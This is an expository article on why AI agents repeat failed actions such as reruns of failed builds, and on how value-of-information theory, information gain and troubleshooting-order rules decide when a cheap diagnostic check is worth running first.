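# Why AI agents repeat failed actions, and whether they can learn to run a cheap check first

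## Retries, diagnostic actions and the choice an agent faces after a failure

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result until it finishes its task or something stops it. Agents write and test software, search the web and send email from people's accounts. Some of their actions fail, for example because a command refers to a file that does not exist or a website does not respond. After a failure, an agent can repeat the action, change it, stop, or first run a quick check to find out why it failed.

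After an action fails, an agent often repeats it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) describes getting stuck on a failed call as a symptom practitioners know well, which developers of agent software try to contain with loop detectors and step limits. Repeating is not always a mistake. Engineers build automatic retries into networked programs because many faults clear up by themselves within seconds. But a failure alone rarely shows what kind of fault caused it.

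### One turn of the loop

The model only reads and writes text. The software around it, called the harness, runs its actions, returns the results and sets limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the model's context, a text that contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool, for instance to run `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool request.

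Gumaan writes one pass as $C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$, where $C_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is the resulting observation, and $\oplus$ means "append". Almost every agent framework appends the action exactly as the model wrote it, so a failed command stays in the context next to the error it produced.

Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* describes a session in which a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the program file and the test file. In the third, it edits the program and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Reading the files is a diagnostic action, which an agent takes mainly to learn why something failed.

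The harness also controls what the agent may do. If a developer blocks a tool, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and must respond to it as it would to any other failure. The developer can also cap the number of turns or the money spent, but Anthropic sets neither cap by default. The model itself can take in only so much text at once. When the record grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may omit details of what the agent has already tried. A run's trajectory is the complete record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations, in order.

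### A build that fails

Suppose an agent has changed a program and starts a build job, the automated process that assembles the program from its source code and tests it. The job fails after 20 minutes, and the harness returns only the line "build failed". The agent can rerun the job, which takes another 20 minutes, or read the job's log, which records each step of the build and takes one minute to read. It can also edit the configuration, the file of settings that the job depends on, or stop and report to the person who gave it the task. Here are two invented trajectories, side by side.

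| Clock | Agent in a retry loop | Agent that checks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Starts the build. | Starts the build. |
| 0:20 | Build failed. Reasoning: "Probably a network problem." Reruns the build. | Build failed. Reasoning: "Could be the network, could be the settings." Opens the log. |
| 0:21 | (build running) | Finds the line `settings/prod.yml: no such file`. Corrects the file name in the configuration. |
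| 0:22 | (build running) | Reruns the build. |
| 0:40 | Build failed. Reasoning: "Still unstable." Reruns the build. | (build running) |
| 0:42 | (build running) | Build passed. |
| 1:00 | Build failed. Gives the job a new name and reruns it. | |
| 1:20 | Build failed. | |

A retry repeats a failed action, either unchanged or with changes unrelated to why it failed. The attempt at 1:00 is also a retry, because the new name makes no difference to a missing file. A retry loop is a series of retries that produces neither progress nor new information.

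If the server that supplies the program's components had instead been down briefly, a plain rerun would have fixed the build at 0:40, while an agent that read the log first would have finished at 0:41. Whether reading the log first is worth the extra minute depends on how likely each cause is and on the consequences of a wrong guess.

Real builds fail in both ways. Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025), in *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures*, examined the job history of 80 software projects at the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS. A quarter of the failed jobs were "flaky", meaning that the outcome switched between failure and success across reruns of the same code. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied 52,610 builds that developers reran on a widely used public build service, and found that 67.73% changed their outcome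 with no change to the code. Much of the gap arises because the TELUS figure covers all failed jobs, while Ge and Zhang count only builds that somebody chose to rerun, often because they suspected the failure was a fluke. Neither number is the chance that a given failed build will pass if rerun. One failed rerun is also weak evidence that a build will keep failing, since 10,406 of the 35,634 flaky builds on GitHub Actions needed more than one rerun before the outcome changed.

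### Transient and persistent failures

If an agent repeats the same action, a transient failure such as a network timeout may go away, but a persistent failure, such as one caused by a wrong file path, will recur until something changes.

Sometimes the error shows whether a retry could work. Microsoft's *Best practices for transient fault handling* treats web server status code 429 (too many requests) and codes in the 500s (faults on the server) as reasonable candidates for a retry. Most codes in the 400s, such as 404 (not found), point to a problem that a retry won't resolve. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives much the same rule, but adds that in large systems a change takes time to spread from machine to machine, so a request that fails as invalid at one moment can succeed at the next.

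In the TELUS data, the most common category of flaky failure, with 15% of cases, was a misconfigured environment variable, a setting that the job reads from outside the program's code. Such an error does not go away by itself, so presumably somebody corrected the setting between runs, and the job then passed on unchanged code. If so, the share of failures that "passed on a rerun" overstates how often repetition alone works.

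Microsoft's *Retry pattern*, a design guide for ordinary software, lists three responses to a failed request: cancel it, retry at once, or retry after a delay. It doesn't list investigating the failure because a programmer sets these rules in advance and a conventional program can only follow them, whereas an agent can investigate by opening the log.

### What an attempt can cost

The most obvious drawback of retrying is the time it takes. Ge and Zhang measured the time from the start of a build's first attempt to the end of its last rerun, including the wait before someone started the rerun, and found a median of 2 hours and a mean of 19. Retrying also costs money. Builds that developers reran used 5 hours of computing on average, compared with about 0.3 hours for other builds. For an agent, every turn adds the price of a model query.

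Retries can also affect other people. Amazon calls them "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. This does little harm while failures are rare, but when a server is failing from overload, each retry adds to the load that caused the failure. Amazon gives the example of a chain of five services that ends in a database, with three tries at every layer. The tries multiply, so the database can receive $3^5 = 243$ times its normal load.

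A retry can repeat an effect that cannot be undone. A request may time out after the server has carried it out, so a missing reply does not show that nothing happened, and Microsoft warns that a retry might charge a customer's credit card twice. Engineers guard against this by making operations idempotent, meaning that doing them several times has the same effect as doing them once. A build job that only compiles and tests a program is nearly idempotent, unlike one that also sends the finished program to customers.

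The alternatives to a retry have drawbacks too. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) point out in *Calibrate-Then-Act* that every step an agent takes to gather information adds fees and delay and burdens the user. Stopping to report can be slow: at TELUS, a request to a specialist team could wait up to 48 hours before anyone looked at it. Reading a log is quick by comparison and has no side effects.

### Beliefs, partial observation and rewards

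A belief is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns, explicitly or implicitly, to the possible states of the world. The agent with the failed build might assign some probability to a network fault and some to a wrong setting. An agent that reruns every failed job without investigating acts as if it were nearly sure that the fault is transient. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) shows how a belief should change, using an example with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. An agent starts with a probability of one third on each of those three and moves east, a move that works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. It does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. It moves east again, still does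 not see the goal, and the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.74. The agent learned something from the second move even though it took the same action and saw the same thing as before. Similarly, a second failed build makes a transient fault less likely and a lasting one more likely.

An agent acts under partial observation when it can see evidence about the state of the world but not the state itself. The standard mathematical model, the partially observable Markov decision process, specifies the possible states, the actions, how each action changes the state, what the agent then observes, and the rewards. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent which responds only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every place that looks the same, and is prone to getting trapped in loops. It needs a memory of what it did and saw. In general, every action in their model both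 changes the world and provides information, so the model has no separate class of information-gathering actions. A robot that drives into a wall, for example, learns that it was in a dead end. A "diagnostic" action is therefore one whose main purpose is to provide information. Ding and colleagues apply the model to language-model agents. In one of their tasks, the hidden state is the format of a data file, and the agent can either test for the format or guess it from the file's name and run its code straight away.

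In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training changes the model's internal numbers to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. Many agents train on an outcome-only reward, which scores the final result of a run and none of the steps. Training therefore reinforces all three reruns if a build passes on the third blind rerun, and it discourages reading the log if an agent reads it sensibly but then botches the repair. Over enough runs, useful steps should be reinforced more than useless ones on average, but a single score at the end of a long run gives little information about any one step.

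### Three things that people call looping

Researchers use "loop" for several behaviours that need different detectors and perhaps different fixes. The narrowest is exact repetition. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as looping when the agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets the same observation. In one run, an agent had to visit servers on a grid and mark each one. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found, so each search returned the same coordinates. A repeated call that returns something new does not count, so rerunning a failed build is not a loop if the build then passes. The definition suits settings where the same call always gives the same result until something changes. It suits builds less well, because an agent can learn something from a second identical failure. It would also flag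 an agent that sensibly checks twice whether a long job has finished.

In near repetition, an agent tries the same idea again with different wording. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a paper on analysing agent failures, defines a "step loop" as consecutive steps that repeat the same action or intent without advancing the task.

  

The renamed build job at 1:00 is an example of this. A program that compares commands character by character will miss it, because detecting it requires inferring what the agent was trying to do.

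An agent can also vary its actions and still find nothing new. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that goes back and forth between the fridge and the microwave until it runs out of steps. The paper's method detects this by checking whether an observation has already appeared in the run, regardless of the action. It would miss an agent that responds to a failed build by opening one irrelevant file after another, because each file contains new text, even though that text doesn't help the agent decide what to do next.

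The measured rate of repetition depends on how repetition is defined. For one model, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found the same call made three or more times in a row in 28.9% of samples, and the same plan restated without learning from feedback in 55.3%.

Why do agents repeat an action that has just failed when they could easily run a check instead? And can they learn to weigh the information a check would provide against the effort of running it?

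## When one check is worth its price: the theory of the value of information

A check is worth running if the agent expects to gain more from the result than it spends to get it. The value of information measures that gain before the price comes off. It is the best expected payoff if the agent decides after seeing the result, minus the best expected payoff if it decides without it. The usual reference is Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to language-model agents that can ask their users questions. In simplified notation, their formula is

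$$\mathrm{VoI} = \sum_{y} p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current belief, and $V(b)$ is the expected payoff of the best action under that belief. Each $y$ is a possible result of the check, $p(y)$ is its probability, and $b_y$ is the agent's belief after seeing it. The agent should run the check if the VoI exceeds the check's price.

In the earlier example of the failed build, suppose a rerun takes $r = 20$ minutes and reading the log takes $c = 1$ minute. The agent thinks the cause is transient with probability $t = 0.5$. If it is, each rerun passes with probability $q = 0.8$, so the agent needs 1.25 reruns on average, or 25 minutes. If the cause is persistent, every rerun fails until the agent makes a 10-minute fix. The next rerun then passes, so the fix and rerun take 30 minutes in total. The fix does no harm if the cause is transient, and the agent can always tell from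 the log which kind of cause it is.

Without the log, the agent's best plan is to apply the fix at once and then rerun the build until it passes. That takes 30 minutes if the cause is persistent and 35 if it is transient, so 32.5 on average. Plans that start with a plain rerun take at least 38.5. If the agent knew the cause from the start, it would need 25 or 30 minutes, so 27.5 on average. The log is therefore worth 5 minutes. Reading it takes one minute, so an agent that checks first finishes in 28.5 minutes on average.

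Before counting the time to read it, the log saves an average of 5 minutes, because half the time it lets the agent skip a needless 10-minute fix. If the log took longer than 5 minutes to read, the agent would do better to apply the fix without looking. Real logs are less helpful than this one. If the log revealed the cause only one time in five and was otherwise useless, it would save an average of 1 minute, which is exactly how long it takes to read.

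### Why free information cannot hurt, and when it can

The value of information cannot be negative for a lone decision-maker who is free to ignore the result. Suppose the agent would apply the fix if it had not read the log. If it reads the log and applies the fix whatever the log contains, it does exactly as well on average as it would have without reading it. If some results make another action better, it can switch in those cases and do better on average.

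Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Let $g(k,j)$ be the payoff of action $j$ when the result is $k$, weighted by the probability of that result. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j).$$

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each result, while on the right it picks one action for all of them. If the same action is best whatever the result, the two sides are equal and the observation is worth nothing. Skyrms credits the best-known statement of the theorem to I. J. Good in 1967, but notes that L. J. Savage had proved a form of it in 1954 and that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s.

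One check can be better than another regardless of the decision at hand. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using the first can match any pattern of losses attainable with the second. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever adding noise to the first experiment's result could produce the second's. Other statisticians proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

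The line "build failed" is an extreme case of a noisy copy, since anyone with the full log could write it. Ignoring reading time, the log is at least as useful as that line for any decision the agent could face. Many pairs of checks can't be ranked this way. For example, neither a test of the network connection nor a test of the settings file is a noisy version of the other, so an agent with time for only one has to work out which is more useful for its current decision.

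The theorem assumes that looking changes neither the situation nor the available actions, and an agent can easily violate these assumptions. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to prove that it is dry. Reading a log changes neither, but running a test script against a live database might. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built artificial tasks in which even reading a record can remove an option.

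The agent must also be certain that it will interpret the result correctly and then choose the best action. This is probably the assumption most likely to fail when a language model reads a long log. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) points out that such agents do not update their beliefs perfectly, and that a misleading search result can leave an agent more uncertain than before. In the build example, an agent that mistook a persistent fault for a transient one, and trusted its reading, would rerun the job indefinitely, and so would have done better not to open the log.

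Information can hurt when several parties interact. Zhang cites Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 result that traders can be worse off if someone announces the outcome before they trade, because they can no longer share the risk. The theorem also needs exact probabilities. An agent has imprecise beliefs if, for example, it can say only that the chance of a transient fault is between 30% and 90%. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not extend to such agents under the plausible decision rules for them. Skyrms notes that it also fails in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world.

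### Information gain

Researchers often score a check by its information gain instead, which is the expected fall in uncertainty. They usually measure uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of possibility $i$. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has an entropy of zero. Information gain is easier to calculate than the value of information because it requires only probabilities, with no estimate of what each action would cost or achieve. But it can rank checks wrongly.

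Suppose the agent knows that the build failed because one of two servers went down briefly. Both are running again, and each is equally likely to have been the one that failed. A status page would show which server it was, removing one bit of uncertainty. But the agent will rerun the build either way, so the page is worth nothing. The log in the running example also removes one bit, and it is worth 5 minutes.

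A check that removes very little uncertainty can also be worth a lot. Say a payment request times out, with a 2% chance that the payment went through. Paying twice would take 500 minutes to sort out, and leaving the bill unpaid would take 60. Without checking, the agent should send the payment again, with an expected loss of 10 minutes. Looking up the payment's status removes only 0.14 bits of uncertainty on average, but it saves those 10 minutes, so it is worth twice as much as the log.

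In 1956 Lindley introduced information gain as a measure of experiments, and he applied it where the aim was to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision. But an agent with a failed build has to reach a decision. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that send each other messages. A query may identify the kind of recipient and still have no value if the best message stays the same.

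Dong and colleagues object that information gain doesn't account for the stakes. They tested this with a guessing game in which an agent asked yes-or-no questions to identify either an animal, for 1 point, or a patient's disease, for 10. A rule that stops asking at a fixed level of confidence treats the two alike. Their agent instead had the language model estimate the probability of each possibility, simulate the possible answers to a question and update the estimates after each one. It then asked the question whose value most exceeded the penalty for asking, or stopped if none did. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold found by trial. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The agent was questioning users, not testing a failed action, but the calculation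 is the same.

### Retry first or check first

So far, the alternative to reading the log has been applying the fix without reading it. An agent in a retry loop instead reruns the build and reads the log later, if at all. The table gives the expected minutes until the build passes.

| Plan | If the cause is transient | If it is persistent | Average at $t = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log first | 26.0 | 31.0 | 28.5 |
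| Apply the fix without looking | 35.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Retry once, then read the log | 25.2 | 51.0 | 38.1 |
| Retry three times, then read the log | 25.0 | 91.0 | 58.0 |

Retrying first helps very little even when the agent has guessed right. If the cause is transient, the agent has to rerun the build anyway, so the first retry wastes nothing, and if it passes the agent never has to open the log. That saves $c$ with probability $q$, or 0.8 minutes. If the cause is persistent, the retry wastes the full $r = 20$ minutes. Weighting each case by its probability, retrying first is the better choice only if

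$$r(1-t) < q\,t\,c.$$

With these numbers, $t$ must be above about 0.96. The rule does not include the length of the fix because both plans make the fix in the same cases.

The flaky share was a quarter at TELUS and about two thirds on GitHub. Both figures are only a rough guide to $t$, but they are far below 0.96.

A retry is also a check, since its outcome is evidence about the cause of the failure. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) similarly assigns a value of information to ordinary actions, because an agent that acts on a guess about what its user wants may learn from the user's correction. In the build example, one rerun takes 20 minutes and yields about 0.61 bits on average, while reading the log takes one minute and yields one bit.

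After a failed retry, the probability that the cause is transient falls from $t$ to

$$t' = \frac{t(1-q)}{t(1-q) + (1-t)}.$$

If the probability that the fault is transient starts at 50%, it drops to 17% after one failed retry, 4% after two and 0.8% after three. An agent that retries a fourth time in case the network was at fault spends 20 minutes on a less than 1% chance of success. These figures assume that each rerun is an independent draw. An hour-long outage would make several reruns fail in a row, so each failure would be weaker evidence of a persistent fault.

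The same beliefs determine whether the log is still worth reading. Compared with a blind fix, reading it is worth $10t$ minutes, because the agent avoids a 10-minute fix whenever the cause is transient. After one failed retry, that value is 1.7 minutes, and the log is still worth reading. After a second, it falls to 0.4 minutes, which is less than the time it takes to read the log, so the agent should go straight to the fix.

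That conclusion holds only if there is a single fix and the agent already knows it. In practice, an agent has often already guessed that a setting is wrong and reads the log to find out which one. Suppose the persistent fault is equally likely to be in either of two settings, each with its own 10-minute fix. Without the log, the agent's best plan at the outset is to fix one setting, rerun the build, and fix the other if the build fails, which takes 41 minutes on average. The log is then worth 13.5 minutes instead of 5.

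An agent does not need a precise estimate of $t$ to choose well here. In the original example, reading the log first is the best plan for any $t$ between 10% and 96%. Below that range the agent should apply the fix without reading the log, and above it the agent should retry. A badly calibrated agent would still choose correctly in most cases, provided it considered reading the log. An agent that retries three times out of habit loses almost half an hour per failure.

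With $t$, $q$ and $c$ unchanged, the advice reverses when a rerun takes less than 48 seconds, and retrying first is better. If a rerun takes six seconds, retrying once and then reading the log takes 5.8 minutes on average, against 6.1 for reading the log first. This is why automatic retries make sense for network requests, which take a fraction of a second, and much less sense for 20-minute builds. The rule compares a single retry with a single check, so an agent that has several tests available, or can start over, has to compare whole sequences of actions.

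### Repairing, replanning or abandoning a plan

In the build example, only one step has failed. In a longer task, a failure can undermine the agent's plan for the remaining steps, as when an airline cancels a flight that the rest of a trip depends on. The agent can then repair the plan and keep the parts that still work, make a new plan from scratch, or abandon the goal, for example by handing the task to a person. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) derives mathematically which of these responses is best.

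Repairing, replanning and abandoning pay, in that order,

$$U_R(d) = V - c_R(d) - \Delta(d) - \sigma n\,\delta_R(d),$$
$$U_P = V - c_P - \sigma n\,\delta_P,$$
$$U_A = W.$$

$V$ is what the agent gets from completing the best plan still available, and $W$ is what it gets from giving up. Repair costs $c_R(d)$ and yields a plan that is worse than a fresh one by $\Delta(d)$. Both amounts grow with the depth of the damage, $d$. A new plan costs $c_P$ however deep the damage is. The last term in the first two lines is the cost to any people or other agents who have relied on the old plan, which is $\sigma$ for each of the $n\delta$ steps that change.

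Repair gets worse as the damage deepens and the alternatives do not, so the best policy uses a threshold depth, $d^*$. The agent should repair the plan below $d^*$ and either replan or give up above it, whichever has the higher value. If $\sigma$ is high enough, repair is better than replanning at every depth.

The depth $d$ is the share of remaining steps that the agent has to reconsider, including all those that depend on a broken step. It therefore varies with how the steps depend on one another. If each of 30 steps relies on the one before, a break at a random step makes the agent revisit 15.5 steps on average. If the steps form three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5, and if they are all independent, it is 1. These counts are worst cases, because a substitute for the broken step may leave the later ones intact. For example, a replacement flight that lands at the same time does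 not affect the hotel booking.

An agent often does not know how deep the damage goes, and measuring it takes work. Let $F$ be the agent's belief about $d$, and let $U_{fb}$, the fallback, be the better of replanning and abandoning. Tewari's value of diagnosis is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(F) = \mathbb{E}_F\big[\max\{U_R(d),\,U_{fb}\}\big] - \max\big\{\mathbb{E}_F[U_R(d)],\,U_{fb}\big\}.$$

This applies the general definition to a choice between repair and the fallback. The agent chooses after learning $d$ in the first term and before learning it in the second.

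Suppose a new plan would be worth 37, and repair would be worth 39 if the damage is shallow and 33 if it is deep, with equal chances. Repair averages 36, so an agent that does not investigate should replan and get 37. An agent that diagnoses first can repair shallow damage for 39 and replan for 37 if the damage is deep. It averages 38, so the diagnosis is worth 1. Now suppose the damage is certainly deep, and the only question is whether repair would be worth 33 or 29. The agent should replan in both cases, so the diagnosis is worth nothing. Diagnosis has value only if the agent believes the damage could fall on either side of the threshold, shallow enough that it should repair or deep enough that it should replan.

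Tewari uses the same argument to defend agents that replan after every disruption without investigating. Always replanning is the best policy if the damage is predictably deep and a new plan is worth more than giving up. The blind fix in the build example is justified in the same way when the chance of a transient fault is below 10%.

Greater uncertainty does not always make diagnosis more valuable. When Tewari widened beliefs spread evenly around the threshold, the value of diagnosis never fell as long as the spread stayed within the possible range of depths. Once the spread reached the edge of that range, further widening added probability only on the side where the agent's default choice was already right. In 375 of 400 such cases, the value then rose and fell. A rule based on total uncertainty, such as information gain, would not account for this.

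Diagnosis is also less worthwhile when new plans are easy to make. If the agent's fallback is to replan, the formulas imply that a diagnosis can never be worth more than the full cost of a new plan, including the disruption to others, because the most it can do is spare the agent that cost. As language models make plans easier to write, $c_P$ falls. If $\sigma$ is also zero, the threshold shrinks towards zero, and the agent does best by replanning at almost every disturbance. Tewari therefore recommends that developers explicitly penalise agents for changing a plan on which other people rely.

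In this theory, it is sometimes rational for an agent to persist with a flawed plan. When disruptions recur and every revision uses resources, the agent does best to leave small problems alone, so it carries on with a plan it would not choose if it were starting again. Each repair can also make the plan harder to maintain, which Tewari calls patch debt. If patch debt grows large enough, the agent should stop patching and rebuild the plan.

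The theory does not cover a plain retry, because a broken step in the model stays broken until the agent revises the plan. It also assumes that a diagnosis reveals the depth exactly. By Blackwell's result, a noisier diagnosis would be worth no more than an exact one.

Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, supports the model with proofs and numerical checks but ran no agents. For the checks, a separate program recomputed the payoffs from the model's definitions. In 3,000 cases, the value of diagnosis was never negative, and it was zero in all 626 where the damage was certain to lie above the threshold. These checks can expose errors in the algebra, but they cannot show whether real agents' costs behave as the model assumes.

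The closest thing to a test of the theory is Tewari's comparison with a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents by other researchers, in which no single strategy was best in every case. Replanning from scratch outperformed the leading repair method only when several disruptions happened at once and the strongest model did the planning. A depth threshold would produce that pattern, but Tewari matched the benchmark's cases to the theoretical model by judgement and did not fit any of its parameters to the data.

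## Choosing a series of tests, and when repetition is right

An agent looking for a fault usually has several things to try, and the order affects the total time. Suppose a web server won't start after an update. The agent believes that exactly one of three things is wrong, and it knows how long each would take to fix and test.

| Suspect | Probability | Minutes to fix and test | Probability per minute |
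|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible library | 0.5 | 20 | 0.025 |
| Wrong setting | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Expired certificate | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

*Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) gives a rule for choosing the order: divide the probability that each suspect is the cause by the effort of testing it, measured here in minutes, and start with the highest ratio. The agent should therefore test the certificate, then the setting, then the library. It always needs the 1-minute certificate test, has an 80% chance of needing the 2-minute setting test, and has a 50% chance of needing the 20-minute library test, so it takes 1 + 1.6 + 10 = 12.6 minutes on average. If it went by probability alone, it would test the library, then the setting, then the certificate, and take 20 + 1 + 0.2 = 21.2 minutes on average.

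Comparing two suspects, $i$ and $j$, that are adjacent in the order shows why the rule works. If the agent tries $i$ first, it skips $j$ whenever $i$ is the cause, which saves $p_i c_j$ on average. The opposite order saves $p_j c_i$. Trying $i$ first is therefore better when $p_i/c_i > p_j/c_j$, whatever else is on the list.

The rule also covers asking for help. Heckerman and colleagues treat a service call as a fix that always works, so its ratio is 1 divided by the time assigned to it. If handing the server to a colleague counts as 10 minutes, the agent should try the certificate and the setting first and then hand over, which brings the average down to 7.6 minutes. A plain retry can also go on the list, as a fix for a transient fault. It belongs near the top if it takes a fraction of a second, and it moves down each time it fails.

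The proof assumes that exactly one thing is wrong, that the time a fix takes does not depend on earlier fixes, and that the agent learns only whether each fix worked. Ordinary debugging can violate all three assumptions. For example, a careless fix may add a second fault. Fixes also often share setup time, a problem that *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information* (2012) studies. Suppose two suspects, each with a probability of 0.35, take a minute each to fix but are on a machine that takes 10 minutes to reach. A third, nearby suspect has a probability of 0.3 and takes 8 minutes to fix. If the agent counts the 10 minutes separately for each remote suspect, the rule puts the nearby one first, and the repair takes about 16 minutes on average. Trying the two remote fixes first reduces the average to about 14 minutes.

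Reading a log violates the last condition, because it can change the probability of every suspect at once. The agent then has to compare whole plans that mix tests and fixes, and the number of plans grows very quickly. Heckerman and colleagues calculate that a device with five parts and three possible observations gives a decision tree with nearly 340,000 endpoints. Their program therefore assumes it can make at most one more observation before it turns to fixes. It takes the best step under that assumption, then recalculates using the result.

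In a test on 1,000 simulated cars that would not start, the program spent an average of $154 per car, compared with $298 for a fixed order that began with the parts that were cheapest to inspect and $457 for a random order. A mechanic who knew the faults in advance would have spent $127. However, the simulation drew its faults from the same probabilities that the program used, so the program's probabilities were exactly right, an advantage that an agent debugging unfamiliar software does not have.

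### Tests that divide many suspects at once

If an agent has many suspects, it can do better with a test that splits them into groups than by trying them one at a time. de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, describe a program that finds faults in digital circuits this way. For every point it could measure, it works out what each possible explanation predicts there and how its beliefs would change with each result. It then picks the measurement that leaves the least expected entropy. This is the same as picking the highest expected information gain,

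$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(b) - \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,H(b_y),$$

where $x$ is the test, $y$ its result, $b$ the current belief and $b_y$ the belief after the result.

One of their examples is a row of four inverters, parts that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The signal at the far end is wrong. If exactly one inverter is faulty and all four are equally suspect, the uncertainty is 2 bits. Measuring in the middle leaves two suspects whatever the result, so the gain is 1 bit. Measuring after the first inverter identifies the faulty one a quarter of the time but otherwise leaves three suspects, so the gain is only 0.81 bits and the middle is the better place to measure. If the first inverter is 2.5 times as likely to fail as each of the others, the gains become 0.95 bits in the middle and 0.99 after the first inverter, so measuring after the first is better. An agent whose data passes through four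 equally suspect programs can use the same method and start by opening the file that the second program produced.

De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when one explanation reaches a probability of about 0.9, or higher if a wrong diagnosis would be serious. Their method assumes that all measurements take the same effort. It also assumes that a quantity keeps its value once measured, which rules out faults that come and go. This is a serious limitation for agents, because their main problem is often telling transient faults from persistent ones. *Spectrum-Based Sequential Diagnosis*, by Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues, later applied entropy to software debugging with a method that picks tests from an existing suite and allows for intermittent faults.

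Statisticians use the same formula in Bayesian experimental design to decide which experiment to run. Machine-learning researchers use it in active learning, where a program chooses which examples to have labelled. Both fields trace it to Lindley, and according to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Bernardo justified it using decision theory in 1979. Roughly, if the task is to report probabilities, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability reported for the true answer, then a test's information gain is its value of information. An agent that has to repair something has different rewards, which is why information gain and value of information differed in the earlier examples.

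David MacKay brought these measures to neural networks in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). He warned that they all assume the list of hypotheses is correct, and that this may be their main weakness. An agent that suspects only the network connection and the settings will choose well between tests of those two, but if the cause is a full disk, it may never check the disk.

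### Looking only one step ahead

De Kleer and Williams used a greedy strategy, looking only one measurement ahead, because planning whole sequences took too much computation. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) identified a condition that limits how much worse a greedy strategy can do than full planning. The condition, also called adaptive submodularity, is a form of diminishing returns: the expected benefit of a test never rises as the agent observes more. If the condition holds and no test has a negative expected benefit, an agent that greedily picks a given number of tests gets at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the expected benefit of the best plan with the same number. Golovin and Krause show that the condition holds, for instance, when each explanation predicts every test result with certainty and the benefit is the total probability of the explanations ruled out so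 far.

They also gave a bound on a greedy agent's total cost to reach a fixed goal, but it turned out to be wrong. Other researchers found an error in the first proof, and *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) then disproved the corrected version with a counterexample that has only four tests. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) gives a bound that still holds. For benefits measured in whole units, a greedy agent's cost is at most $4(1+\ln Q)$ times that of the best plan, where $Q$ is the benefit it has to reach. With $Q = 100$, that factor is about 22. The worst case that Harris and Nagarajan found by computer search was only 1.3 times the best plan's cost.

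Tests don't have diminishing returns when two of them are useful only together. Suppose a program can't connect to a database. If the program and the database use different versions of a protocol, the agent should upgrade one of them. If the versions match, it should look for another cause. Each is equally likely to use version 1 or version 2, reading either version takes a minute, and the wrong response wastes 20 minutes. After the agent reads one version, the chance of a mismatch is still 50%, so that reading has no value by itself. Reading both takes two minutes and saves 10 on average. An agent that looks only one step ahead will guess instead, because it sees no benefit from the first reading.

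Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, proved that choosing each test for its immediate benefit can take far more tests than necessary. They built a family of problems in which the useful tests reveal nothing until the agent has run a specific other test, which also reveals nothing alone. In a version with 1,024 possible answers, a good plan needs 11 tests, but an agent that maximises one-step information gain about the answer, or one-step value of information, needs more than 500 on average.

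They fix this by changing the score. A test now earns credit for each pair of situations that call for different responses if it rules out at least one of the two. The database example has four such pairs, and reading one version earns credit for three of them. An agent that uses this score therefore makes the first reading, even though that reading will not change its belief about a mismatch.

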